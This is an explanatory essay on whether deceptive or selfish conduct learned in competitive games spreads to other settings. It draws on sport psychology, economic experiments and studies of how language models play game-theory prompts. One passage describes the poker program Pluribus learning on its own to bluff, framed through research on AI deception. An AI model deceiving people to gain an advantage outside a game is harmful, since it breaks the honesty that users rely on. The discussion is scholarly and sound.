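# Do dispositions learned in adversarial games carry over to other settings?

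## What would count as a disposition carrying over from a game?

Some games reward conduct that people condemn elsewhere. A poker player who bluffs well wins money, and a footballer who convincingly fakes being fouled wins free kicks. Sport psychologists have long asked whether any of this conduct continues after the game ends. Economists have studied a version of the question in laboratory experiments with small sums of money at stake. Computer scientists now face it too, because they train some AI systems by having them play games to win.

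A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as deceiving people when it is advantageous. It is different from the ability to act that way, since a good actor can play a swindler and never cheat anyone. *Carry-over* is a change in behavior outside a game caused by playing or training in it. Someone who cheats people just as much after taking up poker as before shows no carry-over, even if he often bluffs in the game.

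### A footballer and a poker program

A football team that is ahead late in a match gains from any stoppage, and an injured player stops play. Derbyshire, Angel and Bushell (2016), in *When Pain Brings Gain*, reviewed 183 professional matches and set aside 49 in which neither side had anything obvious to gain from a late delay. In the rest, they counted minor injuries, those that halted the game but led to no substitution or missed training. Teams that stood to gain from a stoppage had about as many of these injuries as their opponents through the first half, but significantly more in the last fifteen minutes. Four of the seven Premier League players interviewed admitted playing up an injury. Each match had only one observer, who knew the hypothesis, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. *Estimation of injury simulation in international men's soccer* also reports results consistent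 with players exaggerating injuries. Across 89 games, it counted 5.22 questionable injuries per team per game and 0.41 definite ones, in which the player bled or went off within five minutes.

The program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built it and showed that it could beat elite professionals. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a filmed hand in which Pluribus bet heavily without the best cards and the professionals folded. Nobody had taught it to bluff, since Facebook AI, which took part in the project, says the program had no examples or guidance on strategy. Bluffing is useful because opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets only on good hands, as Brown explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*.

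Both cases fit the definition of deception that Park and colleagues use, which is systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. The definition can be applied to machines because it does not require the deceiver to have beliefs or goals. A bluff is legal and everyone at the table expects it, whereas a footballer who feigns injury is already breaking a rule to win, and The FA's *Laws of the Game & FA Rules* require the referee to caution the player. This difference may affect what carries over to other settings.

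One prediction is that such conduct stays in the game, so the footballer still files an honest tax return. According to the theory of bracketed morality in sport psychology, athletes adopt a more self-interested moral outlook during play and set it aside afterwards. Kavussanu and Stanger (2017), in *Moral behavior in sport*, trace the term to work by Bredemeier and Shields in 1986. The rival prediction is that the conduct spreads. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, argue that people internalise whatever usually succeeds under the rules they live by, and then keep doing it where those rules no longer apply.

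### Zero-sum and general-sum games

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the others lose. Rock-paper-scissors for a stake of one unit is an example. Each cell gives the row player's gain, then the column player's.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two players' payoffs sum to zero in every cell, so the players have no shared interest. Information that helps one hurts the other, and neither has a reason to be candid. A player using an *equilibrium strategy* cannot gain by switching to another strategy while the opponent's stays the same. Here the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, which ensures that a player does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

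In a *general-sum game*, the players' total payoff can vary, so they may gain or lose together. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example, shown here with payoffs that Peysakhovich and Rand used.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' combined earnings range from 8 if both cooperate to 2 if both defect. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one unit more (5 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0), so in a single round two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 4. This is a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017) gives tax compliance and environmental protection as everyday examples. A player who treats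 a social dilemma like rock-paper-scissors, where one player can gain only at the other's expense, loses most of the available earnings.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Peysakhovich and Rand had some of their subjects play the game above with a 7/8 chance, after each round, of another round with the same partner. A player who defects gains one unit immediately but risks losing the partner's cooperation over an average of seven further rounds. Against an even mix of constant defectors and players of tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), tit-for-tat earns an average of 19.5 units and constant defection earns 10. Other subjects had only a 1/8 chance of another round and could earn 6 units by defecting on a cooperator. For them, defecting gained two units immediately and lost less than half a unit in expected later earnings, so cooperation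 could not be sustained. As intended, the first group mostly learned to cooperate and the second mostly learned to defect. Everyone then played a set of unrelated one-shot games, and their choices in those games are some of the best evidence that conduct can carry over at all.

### How programs learn to play

In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that actions that scored well become more likely. In *self-play*, the program's opponents are copies of itself, so they get harder to beat as it improves. Pluribus began by playing at random and developed its basic strategy through eight days of self-play.

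A *language model* is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. It takes in text and produces text, whatever the subject.

### Four things that can transfer

"Transfer" can mean that a skill carries over from one setting to another. A poker player who gets quick at estimating odds may later choose insurance more sensibly without any change of character. Similarly, *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on two-player zero-sum language games and found that they also reasoned better outside the games. A player could likewise carry over skill at deceiving without becoming more inclined to deceive.

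A player can also take away a belief about what other people will do. Later in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, subjects played a trust game, in which one person may hand over 50 units, the sum triples, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Subjects who had learned to defect expected 33 units back, and those who had learned to cooperate expected 48. A program can also hold an expectation, in a functional sense. When Pluribus looks ahead, its search models each player as continuing with one of four strategies: the one it computed in self-play, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Against opponents who played very differently, its forecasts would be inaccurate and its bets would be misjudged, even though its objective would be unchanged.

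Habits are responses people make without reconsidering the payoffs. Peysakhovich and Rand gave their subjects three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The earlier game clearly affected later generosity among the 65 who got at least one wrong, but the effect was not statistically significant among the 31 who got all three right. This is consistent with a habit that careful thinkers override. *Behind the Paper* describes a related experiment in which people came to the laboratory twice to share money with anonymous strangers and had nothing to gain from being generous. Experience of that setting reduced their intuitive cooperation. The wider theory has weaker support because it relies on an earlier finding that people cooperate more when they decide intuitively. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* lists three attempts to replicate that finding, all of which failed.

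Language models can show something very like a habit. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated 100% of the time, or close to it, when the options were named Cooperate and Defect, even when the payoffs changed. When the options were renamed Circle and Square, their play became noisy and mixed.

The last possibility is a changed preference about other people's welfare. Researchers usually measure this with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other only receives, so expectations about the other's move cannot matter. Peysakhovich and Rand's cooperators gave away 22.7% and their defectors 9.5%. The defectors may have given less because they had concluded that people in general are selfish and deserve little. To check, the experimenters ran an online version with 237 people, in which the recipients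 had not played the earlier game. The gap persisted (27.4% against 16.5%), but the experimenters still do not completely rule out an explanation based on beliefs.

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a model's choice there is evidence of why it cooperates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten, which suggests it cooperated for the sake of later returns. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. That might reflect a preference for mutual benefit, or, as Affonso acknowledges, the model may not reason backwards from the end of the game. The hostile counterpart to a preference for mutual benefit would be *spite*, valuing another agent's loss for its own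 sake.

Of these, habits and preferences are dispositions, but skills are not. Beliefs are harder to classify. A player who expects betrayal may betray first, and this change in conduct may do real damage, but better information should undo it.

### What a convincing test needs

To show that a disposition carried over from an adversarial game, experimenters have to assign people to the game, randomly or otherwise, instead of letting them choose it. They have to measure behavior outside that game, in a setting where the conduct it taught no longer helps the player. Otherwise, a player who keeps deceiving may only be responding sensibly to a second game much like the first. Experimenters also need a comparison group that spends the same time on cooperative or solitary training, because an hour of any game can tire people, earn them money or teach them how the experiment's screens work.

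Peysakhovich and Rand meet most of this standard. They assigned the treatment at random, but by session, and the main experiment had only six sessions. Their one-shot games gave players no selfish reason to be generous to a stranger. They gave the defectors a starting sum of 150 units and the cooperators 40, so that the cooperators would not be more generous just because they had earned more. But there was no neutral group, so the gap in giving could mean that defection made people meaner, that cooperation made them kinder, or both.

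Engl and colleagues did include a neutral group. Their subjects played two identical games at the same time, each with a common fund that doubled contributions and shared them among four people. For some groups, a rule in one of the games confiscated the income of anyone who gave too little. These groups also gave more in the unregulated game than groups with no rule in either game, and the increase was roughly 30 to 40% of the rule's direct effect. Afterwards, subjects who had played under the rule expected more cooperation from strangers and were more willing to match it. So enforcing cooperation in one game can raise it above a neutral baseline in another. Neither experiment trained anyone in a zero-sum game, so whether adversarial play lowers cooperation elsewhere needs a separate test.

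### What imitates carry-over

If a survey found that competitive athletes lie more at work than other people do, that would not show that sport made them dishonest. Athletes choose their sports and coaches choose their players, so the difference could arise without sport changing anyone if ruthless people are more likely to enter and stay. Comparisons between commercial AI models have a similar flaw. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did, but developers differ in many choices, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

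Even among people who all play a game, temperament can make it look as if a disposition carried over from the game when it didn't. Peysakhovich and Rand note that a person who gives generously in one laboratory game tends to give generously in others. Similarly, the footballers who feign most often may also be the ones who inflate their expense claims, even if football did not make them more dishonest. Following players over time helps with this problem, and Kavussanu and Stanger call for more longitudinal and experimental work in sport for this reason.

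Incentives in the situation can also explain the behaviour. When a goal removed a team's reason to delay, Derbyshire and colleagues reclassified the team. The late rise in minor injuries is what one would expect if players were responding to the scoreline, without any lasting trait. Similarly, a player who feigns injury in a match and later exaggerates an insurance claim may be responding to two separate incentives. One way to find out is to change the reward. Under IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026), a player whose injury stops play must, with some exceptions, stay off the field for a minute after the restart, so feigning now leaves the team a player short. A sharp fall in minor injuries would point to incentives, while feigning that continued where it no longer helped the team would look more like habit.

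### Why a language model is testable and a poker program is not

The strategy that Pluribus learned assigns probabilities to poker actions at poker decision points. Brown and Sandholm grouped similar situations together to keep the number of decision points manageable, and the program evaluates between one and fourteen bet sizes at each one. A prisoner's dilemma has no cards or betting rounds, so the strategy can't take it as input and has no output that would mean "cooperate". One could run the same learning algorithm on the prisoner's dilemma, but it would start from random play and build a new strategy that used nothing learned from poker. Pluribus can't act outside poker, so the question of whether it is deceptive there has no answer.

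A language model will respond to any situation that someone can describe in words. Affonso gave 25 models 38 games as text prompts, with neutral names for the options. The models behaved similarly in competitive games, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. That survey did not vary the training, but a developer can copy one model, train the first copy on adversarial games, the second on cooperative games and the third on solitary puzzles, and then give all three the same prompts. Because the copies start out identical, self-selection and temperament can't explain differences between them, whereas no experiment on people can fully rule those out.

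The prompts need to be chosen carefully, though. An eight-billion-parameter model in the cooperative-override study tended to defect in the standard prisoner's dilemma but consistently cooperated in two of six randomly generated social dilemmas. Its defection depended on recognising the standard game, so an experimenter who had tested only that game would have mistaken the defection for a competitive disposition.

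## Do athletes judge right and wrong differently inside sport?

The language model that defected only in the standard prisoner's dilemma was responding to a familiar game. According to the theory of bracketed morality, athletes also respond to being in a game, by thinking in a more self-interested way during play than they do outside it. The sport psychologists Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields developed the theory in the 1980s and called this kind of thinking *game reasoning*. If athletes stop thinking this way when play ends, a sport could reward selfish or deceptive conduct for years without making anyone behave worse outside it.

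### What changes when play begins

In everyday life, decent people give some weight to the interests of anyone their choices affect. According to *Prosocial and antisocial behaviour in sport* (Kavussanu and Al-Yaaribi, 2019), Bredemeier and Shields saw sport as "a world within a world", where players temporarily set aside that responsibility and egocentrism becomes a valued principle. For example, a tennis player whose opponent is limping will hit the ball into the far corner, and nobody expects her to consider whether her opponent needs the win more.

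There are good reasons to tolerate this. The opponent agreed to play and is trying to do the same in return. The rules limit what both players may do, and an umpire enforces them, so neither player has to look after fairness while trying to win. The stakes are also low, since the loser usually loses only a match. That last reason is weaker in professional sport, where people can lose their jobs after a defeat.

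People disagree about how much players' obligations to each other depend on having a referee. Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play* describes the philosopher Steffen Borge's argument that elite players agree only to do their best to win, and leave referees to decide whether they are playing fairly. On this view, Diego Maradona broke no agreement with his opponents when he scored with his hand at the 1986 World Cup, because he had never agreed to referee himself. The same handball would break the agreement in a park game without a referee, because players there agree to something different.

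Bredemeier and Shields proposed firmer limits after interviewing athletes about rough play. All but one of the athletes accepted mild aggression as legitimate. Fullinwider (2006), in *Sports, Youth and Character*, quotes the two conditions Bredemeier and Shields proposed, which they thought any morally mature person would accept. A player must not intend an injury that would foreseeably impair someone's everyday life, and any act meant to injure must be part of the strategic use of the game's skills. A hard tackle that leaves a bruise can meet both conditions. Kavussanu and Stanger give an example that fails the second, the rugby league player Ben Flower punching an opponent twice in the face in the 2014 Grand Final.

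Both conditions concern injury, so they don't settle cases of deception. Kavussanu and Stanger also mention Tom Williams, a rugby player who faked a blood injury in a Heineken Cup quarter-final so that his team could make a substitution the rules did not allow. He injured nobody, but he deceived the officials, and part of the case for tolerating selfish play is that officials can enforce the rules. Fooling a referee is therefore harder to defend than bluffing an opponent, unless one accepts Borge's view that catching cheats is entirely the referee's job.

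### Haan's model of moral reasoning

To test whether athletes reason differently in sport, Bredemeier and Shields needed a way to score moral reasoning. *Sports and Character Development* (Bredemeier and Shields, 2006) explains why psychologists had turned to studying reasoning. In 1928, Hartshorne and May showed that children could not be divided into the honest and the dishonest, because the same child might tell the truth in one situation and lie in another. Lawrence Kohlberg later argued that a person's reasons could be consistent even when their behavior was not. For example, a child who puts loyalty to friends first may lie when a friend needs it and otherwise tell the truth.

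Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning, running from fear of punishment to universal principles. Norma Haan thought his scheme suited philosophers' puzzles better than ordinary life. As Funk (2017) recounts in *Elements of Moral Functioning in Sport and School*, she defined moral maturity as the ability to reach agreements with others through dialogue. She called these agreements "moral balances" and distinguished five levels of skill at reaching them, grouped into three phases.

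| Phase | Level | How the person handles a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilative | 1 | Goes along with other people's wishes or resists them, without negotiating |
| | 2 | Trades like for like, as judged from his or her own side |
| Accommodative | 3 | Puts the harmony of the group first and assumes that everyone is honest |
| | 4 | Relies on society's rules as protection against people who are not honest |
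| Equilibration | 5 | Looks for a solution that suits everyone's interests in the particular situation |

Suppose an opponent kicks a footballer. Reasoning at level 2, the footballer would think it fair to kick back about as hard. At level 4 he would leave the matter to the referee, and at level 5 he might ask the opponent whether the kick was an accident. Bredemeier and Shields hypothesized that people shift towards the egocentric levels, 1 and 2, when they think about sport.

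### What the interviews found

In *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life*, Bredemeier and Shields (1984) gave 120 high-school and college basketball players, swimmers and non-athletes hypothetical dilemmas, some set in sport and some in everyday life. The students' reasoning about sport was less mature on Haan's scale than their reasoning about everyday life.

In a later study, Bredemeier (1994) interviewed children at a summer sports camp, using a method described by Fullinwider. Each 45-minute interview covered four stories, two about sport and two about daily life. In one story of each kind, a girl had to choose between being honest and keeping a promise to a friend. In the other, a boy had to decide whether to risk hurting another boy to stop him doing something unfair. The interviewers asked standard follow-up questions. Raters who had spent a semester learning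 Haan's system gave the child's answers on each story a major score for the main line of reasoning and a minor score for secondary themes. The children were aged 10 to 13, and only the older ones reasoned more egocentrically about sport than about daily life, according to Kavussanu and Ring (2021), in *Bracketed morality in adolescent football players*.

Kavussanu and Ring also note that the gap between sport and everyday reasoning appeared among non-athletes as well as athletes. People who don't compete can hardly have developed it by competing. They may have learned, as spectators or in the playground, that different standards apply in sport. So the gap itself is poor evidence that sport changes how its players think.

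Comparing athletes with non-athletes is more relevant to carry-over. *Moral Growth Among Athletes and Nonathletes* (Bredemeier and Shields, 1986) compared them on general social problems as well as sport dilemmas. If players use game reasoning only on the court, they should do as well as non-athletes on the everyday problems. High-school basketball players did, but college players scored below non-athletes on both everyday and sport dilemmas. The college comparison involved 30 male and female basketball players and 10 non-athletes. When the researchers added 20 swimmers, they found no difference between the swimmers and the non-athletes.

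Of the early results, this one looks most like carryover from the game. But the comparison group had only ten people, and the researchers note that they did not control for students' grades. They also caution that, with only two sports in the sample, they cannot tell whether physical contact, team play or something unrelated to sport set the basketball players apart. The difference might also have existed before anyone joined a college team.

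### Do the scores measure moral maturity?

Jones and McNamee (2000), in *Moral Reasoning, Moral Action, and the Moral Atmosphere of Sport*, argued that the methods of this research were unreliable because they combined ideas from two theories without adhering to either. They also argued that the research was invalid as a study of character because it reduced something complex to the ability to make judgments, and a person can reason well about a dilemma and still cheat.

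Bredemeier and Shields's later account of character is broader and includes empathy, the ability to see other people's points of view, and motivation. They also point to studies linking the maturity of athletes' reasoning to their aggression and their beliefs about fair play, which would mean that the scores are related to conduct. Fullinwider doubts the aggression studies. In one of them, Bredemeier and Shields defined aggression as an attack intended to injure but counted basketball fouls as an objective measure of it, even though a player who fouls a shooter is usually trying to block the shot.

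He also objects that Haan's scoring depends heavily on the scorer, since her manual deliberately does not fix in advance what counts as an answer at each level. This is a serious problem for comparing studies. It matters less for the gap between sport and everyday answers, because a scorer who is harsh about everything will mark down both. But the scorer can see which stories are about sport, and one who expects sport to bring out selfishness might find more of it there.

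A deeper problem is that Haan built a moral ideal into her scale. She held that people should serve their own good and other people's as equally as possible, and the top level describes someone who does. Bredemeier and Shields replied that they score only the structure of people's reasoning, much as a linguist studies grammar without asking whether the sentences are true. Fullinwider is not persuaded, and the problem is particularly awkward in sport because a contest requires each side to put its own victory first. A player who explains this accurately could get a low score without reasoning any worse than usual. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what a contest requires. Bredemeier and Shields could accept this, since they think some game reasoning is legitimate, but then calling it "less mature" is misleading.

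### From reasoning to conduct

Later researchers asked athletes about their own behaviour. In *Bracketed Morality Revisited*, Kavussanu, Boardley and colleagues (2013) surveyed 331 university athletes in one study and 372 in another. The questionnaire listed helpful acts, such as encouraging a teammate or helping an opponent off the floor, and harmful ones, such as criticising a teammate or trying to injure an opponent. Athletes rated how often they did each in sport, and how often they behaved in the same ways towards other students at university.

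The athletes reported more harmful conduct towards opponents than towards fellow students, and this was the largest difference between the two settings. They were also less helpful to opponents. But they were more helpful to teammates than to fellow students, and no more harmful, so they were not simply more selfish in sport.

Kavussanu and Ring repeated the comparison with adolescent footballers, asking about their conduct toward teammates and opponents in football and toward classmates at school. The first study had 190 boys aged 13 to 17, and the second had 296 boys and 306 girls aged 12 to 18. The table shows the average difference between the two settings on a five-point scale from "never" to "very often". A positive number means the conduct was more frequent in football.

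| Conduct in football, compared with conduct towards classmates | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful acts towards teammates | +0.52 | +0.23 |
| Helpful acts towards opponents | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Harmful acts towards teammates | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Harmful acts towards opponents | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.13 |

The average difference for harmful acts towards opponents is small, but among boys it depends strongly on age. In the second study, 12-year-old boys reported treating opponents better than classmates, by 0.16 points. Boys of 15 reported treating opponents worse, by 0.14 points, and at 18 the gap was 0.44 points, or about half a standard deviation. For girls, the gap was 0.16 points at every age. In the first study, which had only boys, the gap also grew with age, by 0.17 points per year.

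Kavussanu and Ring suggest that boys "appear to be socialized through sport into becoming more antisocial over time," but they surveyed different boys at each age instead of following the same ones. The older boys may have behaved worse toward opponents because they had different coaches, or because some of the gentler boys had given up football by then. The 12-year-old boys behaved better toward opponents than they did at school, so facing an opponent isn't enough to make players behave worse.

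### Can athletes' own reports be trusted?

All of these figures are self-reported, and athletes may under-report bad behavior more in one setting than the other. A teenager might readily admit to intimidating an opponent, because his friends admire it, but keep quiet about intimidating a classmate. This would make conduct in sport look worse by comparison than it is. The younger boys' answers are some evidence against this, since they reported more harmful conduct at school than in football.

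The sport half of the questionnaire has some independent support. In a 2012 handbook chapter, Kavussanu reports that teams whose players admitted to more antisocial conduct over a season also showed more of it when observers watched them play. But this comparison was between whole teams, and she says nobody had yet established whether an individual player's answers match that player's behavior. As alternatives to the questionnaire, she describes having coaches rate their players, preferably with more than one coach rating each player, or having trained observers count particular acts on video. For bracketed morality, observers would also have to watch the same people at school or university, which is much harder than filming a match.

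Athletes may also have more chances to help in one setting than in another, so counting how often they help doesn't measure willingness alone. A footballer regularly sees opponents on the ground and can help them up, while a pupil may go weeks without seeing a classmate fall over. In an earlier study, Kavussanu and Ring partly avoided this problem by describing particular situations to university athletes and asking what they would do. The athletes said they were more likely to physically intimidate an opponent than a fellow student, and less likely to help an opponent off the ground than to give similar help to a student. But they were about as willing to lend equipment to an opponent as to lend notes to a student, so even in hypothetical situations the effect depends on the kind of help.

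### How a gap and a correlation can both be true

Kavussanu, Boardley and colleagues found that, in most cases, athletes' conduct in sport was highly correlated with their conduct at university. This is consistent with the gap between the two settings, because average scores can differ even when the people who score high in one setting also score high in the other.

Suppose three athletes score 1, 2 and 3 for harmful conduct at university and 2, 3 and 4 in sport. Each athlete scores one point higher in sport, so their order stays the same and the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. In this example, the differences between the athletes come from temperament in both settings, even though they all behave worse in sport.

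Temperament probably explains much of the correlation. Kavussanu and Al-Yaaribi cite a meta-analysis of 39 studies in which players who behaved antisocially towards opponents also tended to behave that way towards teammates (a correlation of 0.70). Some of the correlation may also come from the questionnaires, because a person who avoids extreme answers will avoid them in both halves.

Neither finding shows whether sport has changed anyone. If a season of competition made each of the three athletes half a point worse both in sport and at university, their scores would be 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 at university and 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 in sport. The gap would still be one point and the correlation still perfect, even though the whole change in conduct had carried over to university. A survey taken at one time therefore can't rule out that sport changes how athletes behave elsewhere, even if it shows that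 they behave differently in the two settings.

### Excuses for bad conduct

Game reasoning would mean that players apply a different standard in sport. Alternatively, they may keep their everyday standard and find ways round it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this *moral disengagement*, the use of mental devices that let people do harm without feeling guilty. Kavussanu and Al-Yaaribi list several that athletes can use. A player might give a foul a milder name, compare it with something worse, play down the injury, blame the victim or say that the coach wanted it.

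Kavussanu and Ring measured moral disengagement in their second study with statements such as "Insults among players do not really hurt anyone". Footballers agreed with such statements slightly more in sport than at school, by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. This difference accounted for only 0.03 points of the 0.13-point gap in harmful conduct towards opponents. Empathy was also slightly lower in sport but explained none of the gap. In the university studies, moral disengagement again explained part of the gap, as did a tendency to judge success by beating others.

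Kavussanu and Stanger also point out that disengagement may result from bad conduct as well as cause it, because players who often behave badly have more to excuse. They do report an experiment that fits Bandura's account. The experimenters prompted some participants to think about their moral identity, the importance they attach to being a moral person, and then described an opportunity for foul play. Compared with a control group, these participants said they were less likely to commit the foul and expected to feel guiltier if they did. If entering a game simply replaced everyday morality, the reminder should have made little difference. But the foul was hypothetical, and people who have just thought about their own morality may want to give a moral answer.

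The two accounts disagree about referees. Defenders of game reasoning hold that a player may legitimately concentrate on winning partly because an official is present. Kavussanu and Ring suggest that officials may promote moral disengagement, because players can shift responsibility on to them. A defender of Borge's position would say that the responsibility really has moved. This disagreement affects what to expect outside sport. If the permission to concentrate on winning depends on a referee, it ends where there is no referee, but players who have practised making excuses can make them in any setting.

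### Is it the game or the other team?

Bracketing may also be partly a form of bias against outsiders, as Kavussanu and Stanger suggest. People generally treat members of their own group better than members of other groups, and team sport divides players into two groups. This bias would explain why the footballers treated teammates better, and opponents worse, than they treated classmates. A general rise in selfishness would not obviously explain that pattern. Kavussanu and Ring also cite a study outside sport, in which children were less willing to share with, help or comfort another child during an art competition between groups than during a competition between individuals or when there was no competition.

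There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Encouraging a teammate helps one's own side win, as Kavussanu and Al-Yaaribi note, so a self-interested player would do it too. Team atmosphere also matters. In the first study of footballers, players felt that their teammates helped one another improve more than their classmates did, and this perception explained 0.12 of the 0.52-point difference in helpful acts.

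Some of what looks like moral disengagement in athletes may also be loyalty to the team. The abstract of *Moral disengagement in sport...or different moral matrix?* notes that research on disengagement has mainly studied Western, educated societies, where morality centres on harm and fairness. In most other societies, loyalty to the group and respect for authority are moral concerns too. A player who commits a foul for the team may therefore be acting on a moral value that the questionnaires treat as an excuse. Funk reports a study of American college athletes that fits this possibility. Those who saw a contest as a kind of war placed more weight on values such as loyalty, but no more on care and fairness. Those who saw it as a partnership, in which opponents help each other improve, placed more weight on both sets of values.

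If bracketing depends on the game, the conduct should stop when the game ends. If it depends on group membership, similar conduct could appear wherever people divide into sides, including between rival firms or political parties, even among people who have never played sport. Studying singles tennis players, who have opponents but no teammates, would be one way to separate these explanations. Kavussanu and Ring studied only footballers and recommend comparing individual with team sports.

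## Does competitive sport change conduct outside it, or attract certain people?

If playing a sport made people less moral, athletes should differ from non-athletes, and those who had played longest should differ most. Some surveys fit this pattern. *Linking Sport Participation With Prosocial and Antisocial Behaviours in Adolescents* cites one by the sport researchers Beller and Stoll, in which high-school athletes reasoned less maturely about moral dilemmas than non-athletes. But Bredemeier and Shields's comparison found a difference between basketball players and non-athletes in college but not in high school.

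Other studies leave out non-athletes and compare people by how much they have played. *Participation in Sport and Moral Functioning* (Kavussanu and Ntoumanis, 2003) describes a 1986 study that measured conduct both in sport and in daily life. Boys who had played more high-contact sport, such as wrestling or judo, reasoned less maturely and reported more aggression in both settings. The same was true of girls who had played more medium-contact sport, such as soccer or basketball. Time spent on non-contact sports, such as swimming or golf, predicted neither reasoning nor aggression.

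### Seasons of play

Kavussanu and Ntoumanis surveyed 221 athletes at a British university who had played basketball, football, hockey or rugby for about eight seasons on average. The questionnaire described four acts: lying to an official, breaking a rule, risking an injury to an opponent, and hurting an opponent deliberately. The athletes rated whether each act was appropriate in a critical game, whether they would do it, and how often they had done it that season.

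Athletes who had played more seasons gave slightly less ethical answers. The twelve correlations ranged from 0.09, for thinking it appropriate to lie to an official, to 0.18, for having lied to one. Even at 0.18, seasons of play account for only about 3% of the variation in how often athletes lied. All four acts happen during a match, so the survey is not evidence about conduct outside matches.

Kavussanu and Ntoumanis explain the pattern by *ego orientation*, the tendency to feel successful when one outdoes other people. In their view, years of competition strengthen this tendency, which then makes athletes readier to cheat. But the same figures could arise if ego-oriented people enjoy competition more and keep playing for longer. Ego orientation had a correlation of 0.26 with seasons played and 0.23 with having lied to an official. If it were the only link between playing and lying, the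 correlation between those two would be 0.26 × 0.23, or about 0.06, whichever explanation is right. The actual correlation between them was 0.18. On this rough calculation, ego orientation explains about a third of the link, and we can't tell from these correlations whether the playing or the ego orientation came first.

### Who stays in sport

Fullinwider puts annual attrition in American youth sport at about 35%. Most of those who leave a team have found something they prefer, but some dislike the coach or can't stand the pressure. By the age of eleven, many of the better players have moved to teams that select players through try-outs.

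Departures like these can produce a link between years of play and bad conduct even if playing changes no one's character. Suppose a league starts with 100 gentle children and 100 ruthless ones, and each year 40% of the remaining gentle children and 30% of the remaining ruthless ones leave. After five years, about 8 gentle children and 17 ruthless ones are left, so the ruthless share has risen from half to more than two-thirds.

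Selection can also make sport look better than it is. Christopher Stevenson, who surveyed the research in 1975, pointed out that organised sport may not attract boys who are likely to become delinquent. A boy who hates being told what to do may be more likely both to skip football practice and to break the law. Athletes would then have cleaner records than other boys even if sport did nothing for them, or did them some harm. Fullinwider fairly concludes that if most studies can't separate selection from causation, they give as little reason to deny that sport improves character as to affirm it.

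### Boys who took up power sports

Researchers can remove some of this difficulty by following the same people over time. In the most disputed study, Endresen and Olweus (2005), of the University of Bergen, followed 477 boys for two years to examine what they called power sports: boxing, wrestling, weightlifting and martial arts such as judo and karate. They found that boys who took part in these sports went on to show more antisocial behaviour outside sport, both violent and non-violent, than boys who did not. *Strength sports are not suitable for children* (2006), a popular account of the research, describes boys of 10 to 12 who got into more fights, committed more petty thefts and skipped school more often.

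Many coaches replied that rough boys choose rough sports. Endresen and Olweus rejected this explanation because they had compared the boys' behaviour before and after taking up the sport and found that it had worsened. That is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, which is that the boys had been worse all along.

It doesn't account for boys whose behaviour was already changing. Delinquency rises steeply in adolescence, and earlier in some boys than in others. A boy of twelve who falls in with an older, tougher crowd may start fighting and lifting weights in the same year because his new friends do both. In kjonnsforskning.no's *Being scrawny is not an option* (2015), a researcher named Hauge describes similar Norwegian weightlifters, many of whom spend time in the city centre, where the milieu can be tough and muscles help in a confrontation. Some of these boys may have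 taken up weights because they were already getting into confrontations. Ruling this out would require measuring each boy's behaviour several times before he started, to see whether it was already getting worse.

Even if the effect is real, competition may not be the cause. Weightlifters don't fight an opponent, so any ideas about toughness they might pick up in the gym would come from the people they train with. A longitudinal study of 43 young people (Reynes and Lorant, 2004) also fits poorly with the idea that practising violence makes people violent. Those who did judo, which consists of throws and holds, became more aggressive, while those who did karate, which consists largely of blows, did not. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but the result is a reason not to treat the martial arts as one activity.

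A much larger American study found a similar link with fighting. According to MomsTeam, researchers at Pennsylvania State University analysed data on nearly 100,000 school students and found that football players were nearly 40% more likely than non-athletes to get into a serious fight off the field. Wrestlers also fought more. Students in non-athletic activities were over 25% less likely to fight, so simply belonging to an organised group does not seem to be the problem. But school football coaches look for large boys who don't mind collisions, and such boys might fight more even if they never played.

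### Sport and juvenile crime

The link looks much weaker when researchers pool all kinds of sport. *Sports Participation and Juvenile Delinquency* (Spruit, van Vugt and colleagues, 2015) combined 51 studies with 132,366 adolescents in total. It counted only violations of the law outside sport, so it excluded studies of aggression or general antisocial behaviour, such as the Bergen study. The average correlation between playing sport and delinquency was 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.023 to 0.033).

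In a large group of teenagers where half play sport and half have broken the law, a correlation of 0.005 would mean that athletes were only half a percentage point more likely than non-athletes to have broken the law. The interval runs from about two points less likely to about three points more likely.

An average effect near zero could still hide real effects in both directions. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 4% of the variation among the results, so the studies disagree mostly for other reasons. Spruit and colleagues suggest that sport may protect some teenagers by giving them something to lose or an adult who cares about them, while a competitive ethos or a drinking culture may harm others.

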